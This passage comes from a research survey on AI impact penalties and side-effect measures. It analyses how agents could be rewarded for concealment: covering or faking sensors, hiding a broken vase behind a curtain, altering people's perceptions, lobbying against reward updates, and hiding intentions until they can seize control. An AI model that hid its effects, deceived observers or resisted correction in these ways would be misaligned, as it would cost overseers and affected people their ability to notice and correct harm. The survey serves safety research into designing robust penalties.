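Their agent imagines that a second task will follow the current one. The second task is to reach some state y, chosen at random from all possible states. The agent earns an extra reward of

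β × D × the average over all y of E[γ^N(s; y)]

where N(s; y) is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from s to y, and β sets how much future tasks matter. D is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise.

By itself, this reward encourages interference. If someone is about to eat the sushi, every future task involving it will become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline, for example by doing nothing, and now attempts the same future task. The agent receives the reward only once both agents have reached y, so the larger of N(s; y) and N(s′; y) replaces N(s; y). The agent then gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway.

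In a world without chance events, this version of the future-task reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose the reference agent needs two steps to reach y, but the real agent has made a mess and needs five. With γ at 0.9, the future-task reward for y is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the relative reachability penalty is 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.22. The reward equals 0.81 minus the penalty, and the 0.81 depends on the baseline, not on the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in such a world, an agent with no task of its own could do no better than follow the baseline. They left worlds with chance events for later work.

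They also recommend running the baseline from the start of the task instead of the previous step. The stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to close a front door it has opened, even if the wind will then knock over a vase indoors. A baseline run from the start does give it a reason, but can also bring back the incentive to offset.

### What the gridworld tests found

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared several measures and baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing it down into a corner is quickest but leaves it stuck, while pushing it right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Either push makes the starting state unreachable, so the penalty for failing to return to the baseline was the same for both, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability or AUP, the agent pushed the box right under every baseline. But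 in another grid world, both measures led the agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt when the baseline was the starting state.

When the same tests used the initial-inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off-switch, while those also penalised for gains left it alone. However, Armstrong's subagents can defeat a penalty on gains in ability but not one on losses.

The 2020 experiments measured how often trained agents interfered or caused side effects. The last two columns come from puzzles where the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places it cannot retrieve them from.

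| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

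The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural network that estimated the future-task values could handle that puzzle and cut the side effects by about two thirds, but it was less reliable than the exact method on the easier levels.

In all of these tests, the agents received the full state at every step. In 2018 they also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The results show that the formulas can identify the right changes, but they provide no evidence about hiding because the agents had no sensors to cover or feed false data.

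### A vase and a camera in four states

A small invented example shows what happens when the agent can cover a camera. A vase is either intact or broken, and a camera is either open or covered, which makes four states. The agent can break the vase but not mend it, and it can cover and uncover the camera any number of times. In the baseline state, the vase is intact and the camera is open. There is no discounting, so each state counts as either reachable or not.

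| What the agent has done | States it can still reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Covered the camera | 4 | 0 |
| Broken the vase | 2 | 0.5 |
| Broken the vase and covered the camera | 2 | 0.5 |
| Broken the vase and glued the cover on | 1 | 0.75 |

Breaking the vase makes both states with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4. Covering the camera does not make either state reachable again, so it does not reduce the penalty, and covering it permanently makes the penalty larger.

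Now suppose the designer computes reachability over observations. The camera can produce three pictures: an intact vase, a broken vase and darkness. An agent that breaks the vase can normally never get the first picture again, so its penalty is still 1/3. But if the agent has a photograph of the intact vase that it can hold in front of the lens, it can still get all three pictures after breaking the vase, so its penalty is 0.

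Reachability depends only on what the agent could do, so the agent doesn't even have to use the photograph. The vase robot had to fix its photograph over the lens before a program took the reading, but here the penalty would be zero even if the camera showed the broken vase. Turner preferred observations because the designer then doesn't have to list what the world contains, but using observations also makes this loophole possible.

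The photograph doesn't change the penalty on states. It gives the camera a third condition, which makes six states in total, and breaking the vase rules out three of them, so the penalty is still 0.5.

The penalty on states can still miss damage. If the agent could mend the vase, the undiscounted penalty for breaking it would be zero, even if the agent never mended it. Discounting helps because it counts an intact vase as less reachable when the agent would first have to repair it.

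### Scoring the predicted state

A robot does not receive the state of the world, but it can apply a penalty to the states it predicts. The remedy is for the agent to use the model and the penalty function it has before it acts. For each plan, it calculates

score = Σ P(s | plan) × (task reward in s − μ × d(s; s′))

where the sum runs over possible outcomes s, and P comes from its present model. Future camera readings do not appear in the formula. Past readings matter only because they helped to build the model.

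Penalizing differences in the predicted state removes the gain from tampering with sensors. The vase robot benefited from hiding the damage only because this reduced the number of differences that the penalty counted. Hiding the damage does not repair anything, so it cannot reduce the number of differences in the predicted state. Raising μ also works as a designer would want, since the robot takes the detour whenever μ is above 2, whether or not it has a photograph.

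#### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

The idea goes back to Hibbard, whose agent computes its score from a model it has learned. If q is the model and h is the agent's history of actions and observations, the utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's hidden variables, and the sum runs over all such histories.

Hibbard's other example has three switches that follow a repeating pattern, except that on 1% of steps one of them flips unexpectedly. The agent sees two switches and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. As in the single-switch example, the delusion box would make its guesses worse, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard adds that if the pattern never varied, an agent that had learned it would have no reason to keep watching the switches. He argued from these two examples and did not prove a result for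 agents in general.

Everitt and Hutter later stated a similar idea more formally. They divide each state into an inner part and a "delusion", which determines how the agent perceives the inner part. An agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the inner part. If its utility is instead whatever reward it perceives, the best state is one whose delusion always shows the maximum reward. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, so the difficulty is building an agent whose utility depends on the inner part.

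#### Demski's bridge

Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), explains why evaluating plans with the current utility function is not enough. Suppose designers train a network to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images, and the agent judges its plans with this network. The agent has no reason to alter the network, but it can still get a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Designers could train the network to reject such videos, but they could not foresee every trick.

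Demski proposes instead that the agent learn a model of the world purely by prediction, and that designers train a separate classifier on the states of that model. The classifier should then reject the video because the plan does not involve building a bridge, even if no training example contained a video. If the agent's understanding of physics changes, designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

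To remove the incentive to hide effects, an impact measure must apply its penalty to world states, and the agent must evaluate future states with its present model. If the agent applies its present penalty to future pictures instead, it can plan to fake them, as the AUP agent did with its screen. If it penalizes states but uses whatever model it will have later, it can plan to corrupt that model.

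### What the remedy assumes

#### The model is correct

A model can be accurate about most plans and still fail to protect the vase. Suppose the robot considers 100 shortcuts, all of which would break the vase. Its model predicts this correctly for 99 of them but wrongly predicts that the last one is harmless, so the robot chooses that one. Searching for the plan with the best score tends to find the plans whose damage the model underestimates, and a more thorough search finds more of them.

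Relative reachability requires more of a model than most penalties do, because the agent has to predict everything it could still do as well as what will happen. The measure is also ambiguous under partial observability. R could mean what the agent could reach if it knew the state, or what it can reach with the knowledge it has. Under the second definition, an agent that covers its own camera incurs a higher penalty because it becomes worse at finding its way. But a version that also penalises gains in reachability would discourage the agent from learning anything useful.

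#### The penalty refers to the right thing in the model

A designer cannot say in advance which variable in a learned model will represent the vase. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, and having it search its model for something that matches. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps exploring. In the example with three switches, the specification was "the variable that the agent does not observe", which works only because there is exactly one such variable. Hibbard leaves the matching method to research on recognising people and objects.

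*Stable Pointers to Value II* identifies a harder problem that arises because people must label the training examples. A classifier might learn the intended concept of a bridge or the concept "a situation that people labelled as a bridge". The second concept always fits the examples at least as well, because it also reproduces any labelling mistakes. Adding negative examples does not help, because an example that ruled out the second concept would have to be both labelled as a bridge and not labelled as one.

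If the same thing happened with a damage penalty, it could bring back the incentive to hide. A classifier trained on reported cases of damage might learn to detect the reports instead of the damage. The agent could then avoid the penalty by preventing the report, even though the penalty is officially defined over world states.

A reader of Demski's post raised a related objection. Sensor data are part of the physical world, so a model of the world can include them, and a classifier trained on the model's states might still learn to recognise the picture of a bridge rather than the bridge itself. Applying the classifier to states therefore allows it to learn the right concept but does not guarantee that it will.

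Demski tentatively proposes having people judge invented cases, including worlds with bridges but nobody to label them. For a damage penalty, this could be a broken vase in an abandoned house. People could judge these cases only if the system could explain its learned model in terms they understood, which Demski considers a difficult problem itself.

#### Nobody else deceives the sensors

The remedy removes the agent's own motive for deceiving its sensors but does not stop other people from deceiving them. Suppose a hacker feeds the robot's camera an old picture of an empty room. The robot concludes that there is no vase, predicts no damage and drives into the vase. Using the present model does not help, because the false picture corrupted it before the robot began to plan.

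AI safety researchers call this problem causal environment hacking, because the deceiver controls the causes of what the agent senses. It affects any measure that the agent has to infer from sense data. A bump sensor or a second camera may expose an ordinary hacker. But a very capable agent might consider the possibility that a distant party is simulating all of its surroundings, in which case every sensor reading would fit the deception. One suggested solution is to prevent the agent from modelling such parties.

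### Comparing software before and after

These assumptions are easier to meet in software, where a test program can often read the state directly. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark by Trivedi and colleagues, is an influential example. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld as simulating nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Venmo and Amazon, with data on about 100 fictional people stored in 101 database tables. Agents carry out 750 tasks by writing code, and hand-written tests then check the final state of the database. The tests also check for collateral damage, meaning changes the task did not call for.

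Later benchmarks made this comparison more systematic. In one task from Pysklo and colleagues, an agent must find two copies of a text file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy, and tag the other. If it also changes an unrelated file, it scores zero, however much of the rest it got right.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies a similar comparison to 507 business cases, such as insurance claims and retail returns. The agent can work in any order, but the final records must match a prepared correct state. This catches duplicate tickets and changes to unrelated records. Some requirements can't be checked from the database alone, so they need additional checks.

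A simple baseline, the starting state, works well here because only the agent changes the test environment. Pysklo and colleagues start every run from the same state and isolate it from other runs, so the starting state is the same as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. In a real office, other people edit the same calendar while the agent works, so a comparison with the starting state would bring back the incentive to interfere.

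Such comparisons can also inform the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a filesystem that summarizes every file change for the agent after each command. The paper tests four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does damage, such as deleting source files. On an ordinary filesystem, none of them reliably prevented the damage. With the new filesystem, Claude Code sometimes noticed the damage and restored an earlier snapshot. When it accepted the damage, the filesystem still held the changes back so the user could reject them.

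#### What lies outside the snapshot

A comparison of world states covers only what its designer saves. Programmers often review an agent's work with a Git diff, which lists code changes but omits databases, caches and running services. In an experiment reported in *Returning to Development States* (2026), researchers stopped a coding task partway through and gave new agents either a fresh start, the code changes alone or a snapshot of the whole machine, including the database. The new agents finished the task in four of five attempts with the snapshot, and in none of five with either the fresh start or the code changes. The researchers were studying how to resume work, but their result also matters for impact measures. If an agent's penalty depended only on the Git diff, the agent could wreck the database without increasing the penalty.

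Even a full snapshot covers only what is on the machine. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 169 of the 337 runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the simulated workspace, for example by sending an email to a customer. A snapshot can record that the email was sent but not what the customer did after reading it.

Comparing only two moments also misses whatever the agent does and undoes in between. If it gives an outsider access to a file and revokes it a minute later, the two snapshots may be identical even though the outsider has copied the file. *Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids this problem by checking every successful change against a list of permitted ones. This works because its agents can act only through a fixed set of tools that record each call. The designers still have to decide what to permit. Three independent reviewers judged a sample of the changes, and their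 majority judgment matched the benchmark's on 72 of the 78 changes with a clear majority.

### How the proposals compare

The table shows whether each penalty would still reward an agent for four kinds of evasion, and what each answer assumes.

| Penalty based on | Blinding sensors | Faking input | Displacement | Avoiding knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | No, if blank readings keep counting as changes | Yes, if a good fake takes less effort than care | Yes, for whatever the sensors miss | Yes, if damage stays out of view until someone looks |
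| A learned representation | No, if the encoder registers blank pictures as changes | Yes, if the fake produces the expected code | Yes, for whatever the encoder drops | Yes, if unseen damage leaves the code unchanged |
| Attainable utility over observations | No, if losing the sensor costs more than it saves | Yes, if the agent can control its later observations | Less, if damage affects the auxiliary goals | Yes, if learning would raise attainable scores |
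| Twenty billion questions | No, if the variables describe the world | No, if no variable is merely a signal on a wire | Yes, for harm outside the list | No, if the AI calculates the penalty once, before acting |
| Detectability by an ideal observer | No, if the observer has other evidence | No, if faking leaves traces | Yes, for harm that leaves no trace | No, if the AI averages correctly over what it might learn |
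| Beliefs, in proportion to probability | No, if the agent updates consistently | No, if its model represents the fake | Yes, for whatever the model omits | No, if the penalty stays proportional |
| Relative reachability or future tasks, over states | No, if the agent receives the true state | No, if the measure never substitutes observations for states | Yes, if the states leave out something that matters | No, if the agent already sees the full state |
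| Predicted states, with the present model | No, if the model is correct | No, if the penalty refers to the vase and not its picture | Yes, for effects that the model omits or underestimates | No, if the penalty averages over possible states |
| Software snapshots | No, if the agent cannot disable the comparison | No, if the agent cannot alter the saved copies | Yes, for effects outside the snapshot | No, if the comparison runs whatever the agent knows |

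## Why can a penalty on true world states still reward hiding from people?

People who notice an effect of the agent's actions usually respond to it, and their response changes the world further. A penalty on world states counts those changes too, because they would not have happened without the agent. The agent can therefore lower its penalty by keeping people from noticing, even if its model of the world is perfect and there is no sensor for it to fool.

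In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, a penalty on states has no path that runs through a camera, but it does have this one:

- action → what people see → what people do → state of the world → penalty

AI safety researchers illustrate the problem with an AI that has to paint all the cars pink with as little impact as possible. The owners' reactions to seeing their cars would add to the AI's impact, so it has a reason to obscure their view. A more powerful AI might alter people's brains so that they don't notice, or so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. Designers could exempt all consequences of completing the task from the penalty, but that would also exempt pink paint made of self-copying machines that keep spreading after all the cars are painted.

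Altering a brain is a large change, and a good measure would penalise it heavily. The AI still gains by altering one if the measure treats a person as one object among many, or if doing so prevents enough reactions. Turner remarks that an AUP agent might do small harms it expects nobody to discover. The mechanism is the same, because discovery could lead to the agent being switched off, which changes what it can attain.

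Agents can also have a reason to hide things without any impact penalty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that could tamper with its own reward but expects people to shut it down if they find out. It would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that an agent has an incentive to modify any human enforcement process that stands between it and its goal. These agents hide things to protect future reward, whereas an impact penalty can make hiding worthwhile even when the agent has no reward left to earn.

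### An accident and two baselines

Suppose a robot has finished its work and collected its reward when it accidentally breaks a vase in an alcove. The penalty is 3 points for each feature of the house that differs from the baseline, and the robot predicts the state of the house correctly. If the owner finds the pieces, she will move the lamp, the chair and the mirror to another room and lock the door, which makes four more changes. The robot could draw a curtain across the alcove so that she never finds out. This takes 1 point of effort and changes one more feature.

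The initial-inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. Compared with that baseline, five features differ after discovery, for a penalty of 15 points. Only two differ if the robot hides, for a penalty of 6 points, and the effort of hiding adds 1. The robot therefore draws the curtain, since hiding totals 7 points rather than 15.

Under the stepwise-inaction baseline with rollouts, the vase is already broken in both predicted futures. If the robot does nothing and leaves the pieces to be found, the two futures are identical and the penalty is 0. If it draws the curtain, the futures differ in five ways, because the curtain is closed and the four things the owner would have changed stay as they were. The robot would lose 15 points for these differences and 1 for effort, 16 in total, so it leaves the alcove open.

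The owner's reaction is a departure from the first baseline, so the robot reduces its penalty by preventing it. The second baseline already includes her reaction, so preventing it adds to the penalty.

The stepwise baseline achieves this by giving up the incentive to put things right. Suppose the robot could also mend the vase perfectly, for 2 points of effort:

| What the robot does after the accident | Cost against initial inaction | Cost against stepwise inaction |
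|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pieces for the owner to find | 15 | 0 |
| Draws the curtain | 7 | 16 |
| Mends the vase | 2 | 17 |

Mending loses the robot the fewest points under the first baseline and the most under the second. The stepwise baseline also discourages the robot from telling the owner about the vase. If she would never have looked in the alcove, telling her would lead to her four changes, and the robot would lose 12 points.

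A penalty on true world states can also reward hiding an effect before it happens. Suppose the vase is still whole, the robot's next job takes it through the alcove, and avoiding the vase would lower its score by 10 points. Breaking the vase in plain view would lower it by 15, because the rollout includes the owner's reaction. If the robot draws the curtain first, it loses 4 points for the curtain and only 3 for the breakage, since the owner will no longer find out. That total of 7 is less than the 10 it would lose by avoiding the vase, so the robot scores higher by breaking the vase behind the curtain.

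### Who is responsible for people's reactions?

A designer could choose not to penalize the agent for what people do in response to it. Turner tried this in *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, where "clinginess" means an agent's tendency to stop the rest of the world, including people, from changing anything. In one version, the penalty compares a prediction in which the robot carries out its plan with one in which it does nothing. In both, the person behaves as she would after seeing the robot carry out the plan. In the accident example, the owner's four changes therefore appear in both predictions and cancel out. The penalty for being discovered is then only 3 points, less than the 7 for hiding.

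But this lets the robot cause damage through people. If a vase is in its way, it can persuade a visitor to throw the vase out and incur no penalty. Turner could not find a way, without making value judgements, to distinguish someone whom a robot forces at gunpoint to break a vase from someone who simply decides to break one after the robot has acted. Penalizing the robot for people's actions gives it a reason to control them, while ignoring those actions lets it use people to avoid the penalty. Turner thought this trade-off might be fundamental.

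A commenter doubted that penalizing an agent for people's reactions would lead it to freeze them in place, because that would itself be a very large effect. The penalty might instead teach the agent to avoid undue influence. This objection is fair for drastic forms of control, but drawing a curtain to block people's view is a small change that prevents several others.

Turner also noticed that people would react to an AI that did nothing. They would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another one. The initial-inaction baseline for the accident therefore probably includes the owner's reaction to the idle robot, which might be to return or replace it, rather than a house where everyone ignores it.

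### Side effects on what people believe

Another approach treats the owner's mistaken belief as a form of damage. To discourage hiding, the penalty has to apply to false beliefs, whether or not the agent has changed them. Simply adding her belief to the list of features would strengthen the incentive to hide, because she believes the vase is whole in the initial-inaction baseline. The curtain preserves that belief while discovery changes it, so the penalty would now be 18 points for discovery and still 7 for hiding.

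In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) call the wider problem an epistemic side effect, meaning a change in what someone knows or believes that the agent's objective did not specify. The agent might create a false belief by secretly changing the world, as when someone eats the last of a cake that you expect to have after dinner. It might also leave people ignorant of where things are by moving them to unknown places. Even a true belief can be an unwanted side effect, for example if a robot reveals a surprise party.

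Their formal proposal does not penalise false beliefs directly. It gives the robot a bonus when it finishes, based on how well a person can do afterwards:

bonus = α × the average of V(h, s)

Here s is the state in which the robot leaves the world, h is everything the person has observed, and V(h, s) is the total reward the person can then expect. The formula includes both because h determines what the person will do and s determines what will happen as a result. It averages over the robot's guesses about the person's goals and habits, and α sets how much the person's reward matters. A designer can cap the average at its value before the robot started, so that the robot earns nothing extra by improving the person's situation.

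Klassen and colleagues tested the bonus in a small simulated kitchen. The robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal and leaves. Then a person who did not see what the robot did comes in. The person cannot see inside closed cupboards. The table shows how many points the person lost because of the robot.

| Situation | With the bonus | Without a bonus | With a bonus that assumes the person sees everything |
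|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants dishes and will check both cupboards | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Person wants utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person wants dishes and will check only one cupboard | 0 | Never finishes | 0 |
| A "Wet Floor" sign stands in the robot's way | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the first three cases, the robot with the bonus gave up 4 points of its own reward to put everything back where the person expected it. In the fourth, it went around the sign instead of knocking it over, so the person did not slip.

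The last case is less reassuring because the robot helped the person by keeping something out of sight. It closed the cupboard so that the person would not see the food, eat it and fall ill. The bonus depends on how well people do, so what they know matters only as a means to that. The curtain lowers the bonus if the robot's model of the vase's owner includes a wish to put flowers in the vase tomorrow, but raises it if the model includes only the effort of moving furniture and locking doors. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no direct way to penalise false beliefs.

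The method also requires the robot to see the full state of the world, know what the person has observed, and have a reasonable range of guesses about that person's goals and policies. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the possible policies by hand. The person also acted only after the robot had finished, whereas people in a real house act while the robot is working.

A penalty on true world states lacks, among other things, an explicit model of the person's beliefs. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) provides one. Its agent knows the true state and everything an observer sees. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work out what the observer believes, and its reward can depend on how far that belief is from the truth. In the accident, a penalty on the owner's false belief about the vase would have to exceed 8 points for the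 agent to lose more by using the curtain than by being discovered.

The same model could help an agent hide things. Lepers and colleagues note that related planning methods cover both informing an observer and concealing the agent's goal, which is called obfuscation. Their model also assumes that the observer thinks the agent is simply pursuing some task and doesn't suspect it of managing what she sees. An owner who knew about the curtain trick would draw different conclusions from a closed curtain.

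### When a helpful assistant hides information

A rule that penalised every action that leaves people less well informed would be simpler but could be too strict, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. In the partially observable version, each may see only part of what is happening.

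An assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise, without knowing the true state.

In the paper's main example, a person asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, the graphics-card package. There are up to ten, and the assistant can remove any of them from the list. It knows which versions will work with the person's other software but cannot send a message, so the best it can do is remove the incompatible ones. If two of ten available versions are compatible, a person choosing blindly succeeds one time in five from the full list and every time from the shortened list. In every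 optimal solution to this game, the assistant interferes with what the person sees, even though it has no goals of its own.

Emmons and colleagues prove that this kind of interference is unnecessary in two cases. In the first, the assistant has no private information, meaning the person's observations already reveal everything the assistant sees. In the second, the assistant can tell the person everything it knows without giving anything up. In the first case, the best solution can even include honest reporting. In a variant of the CUDA installation example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant turns error logging back on so that the person can see whether the installation failed.

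If a person knows that the assistant's policy is to remove only incompatible versions, they learn more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore define a second kind of interference, which applies to policies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal solution that avoids it. They use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the policy can form accurate probabilities about the world despite the missing information.

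An assistant may interfere for two other reasons. The first is to learn what someone prefers, for example by presenting a choice between two similar computers as a choice between two different kinds. This is unnecessary if the assistant and the person can communicate freely in both directions. The second is that people make mistakes, and better communication does not remove this reason. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. In the model of human error that Emmons and colleagues use, people choose wrongly more often when the options seem close in value. The person earns 3.86 points on average with the manual. With the summary, the better setting always seems to be worth 4 points, midway between 1 and 7, and the person earns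 3.93 on average.

They also simulated a person choosing among five products, some of which the assistant could hide. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four, which left the person no choice. With a more rational person, hiding too many products destroyed information that only the person had. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the reward.

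#### Is a blanket penalty too strict?

For an assistant that searches, filters or summarises, the penalty would probably discourage the shortened list and the short summary, both of which help the person. The loss is small if the assistant can show the full list and mark the compatible versions, but Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

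These results give weaker support for an agent hiding its own side effects. They concern an assistant that shares the person's goals, whereas designers add an impact penalty because they are not sure the agent does. None of the examples involves an assistant covering up damage it caused, although an owner who panics over a broken vase would resemble the person who makes mistakes. A narrower penalty could apply only when an agent obscures evidence of its own changes. The agent could still filter other information, preferably with the transparency and user controls that Emmons and colleagues suggest.

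Their definition would need to change before it could serve as such a penalty. It doesn't count drawing the curtain as interference, because doing so changes the state of the curtain, and no other action has exactly that effect while leaving the broken vase in view. The definition would miss most physical ways of hiding something for the same reason.

### Penalties for touching sensors

A forbidden area around a piece of equipment is easier to define than hiding. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an AI that runs a car factory and earns reward for the cars a sensor counts. The AI could raise the count by feeding false data into the computer it runs on. Holtman places that computer in a separate building, surrounded by 5 metres of mostly empty space. Breach sensors on the computer monitor this space, and the AI's reward function includes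 a penalty for anything that enters it.

Holtman caps the reward for cars at twice the expected production rate, which limits how much the AI can gain from false data, and makes the penalty large enough to cancel the maximum gain. A much larger penalty would be dangerous because a capable AI would divert resources from making cars to guarding the computer against natural disasters and possible attackers, and might endanger people who had no intention of attacking it.

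The AI might still find a way past the breach sensors. To guard against this, Holtman suggests putting the same kind of sensors around a button in the factory that shuts the system down. The AI gets a high reward if it presses the button without setting off the sensors, so an AI that has learned to evade them gains more by pressing the button first.

Two weaknesses remain in this design. First, the AI can stage fake scenes in front of the sensor that counts cars, without entering a forbidden area. Holtman would rely on people to discover such tricks and correct the reward function. Second, the penalty deters the AI only if the AI predicts that the breach sensors will react. In one of Holtman's thought experiments, the AI paints pink polka dots on a robot and sends it into the building. The AI has never encountered such a robot, and its learned model wrongly puts the chance that the sensors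 will react at 0.027% per step. No reply to this design or extension of it seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest experimental evidence is still that of Uesato and colleagues, whose agent learned to tamper in ways that a detector missed.

A breach penalty would help the vase's owner if the robot had to disable a camera to keep her from finding out. The robot loses 15 points if she finds out and 7 if it hides what happened, so any breach penalty above 8 would make hiding the worse choice. But the robot uses a curtain, which blocks the owner's view without disabling a sensor. To protect her view with a forbidden area, the area would have to surround everything she might look at, which would leave the robot nowhere to work.

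A breach penalty is also hard to size when the impact penalty has no upper limit. If the owner would change 20 things instead of four, the agent would lose 63 points if discovered, and the breach penalty would have to exceed 56. Holtman's method works because the reward has a cap, but Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an impact penalty without one. If a designer caps the impact penalty as well, an agent that has reached the cap can do more damage without further penalty.

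Another part of Holtman's design deals directly with people's reactions. People can upload a new reward function through a terminal, and an AI would ordinarily try to prevent updates that lower its score, for example by hiding the fault that would prompt them. Holtman therefore includes a balancing term that adds to the AI's reward the difference between what it expected under the old function and what it expects under the new one. In a simulated factory, people decide to switch from petrol cars to electric ones. Without the balancing term, the AI lobbied to delay the decision, and when its lobbying was effective enough, the switch never happened. The AI did not lobby when the term was included.

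Giving the vase robot 12 points when the owner finds the pieces would similarly reduce its loss from discovery to 3, and the robot would leave the curtain open. But this is equivalent to exempting her reactions from the penalty, so the robot could again cause damage by getting her to do it. Holtman's balancing term avoids that problem by compensating the AI only for changes to its reward function, so it doesn't compensate for furniture the owner moves or doors she locks.
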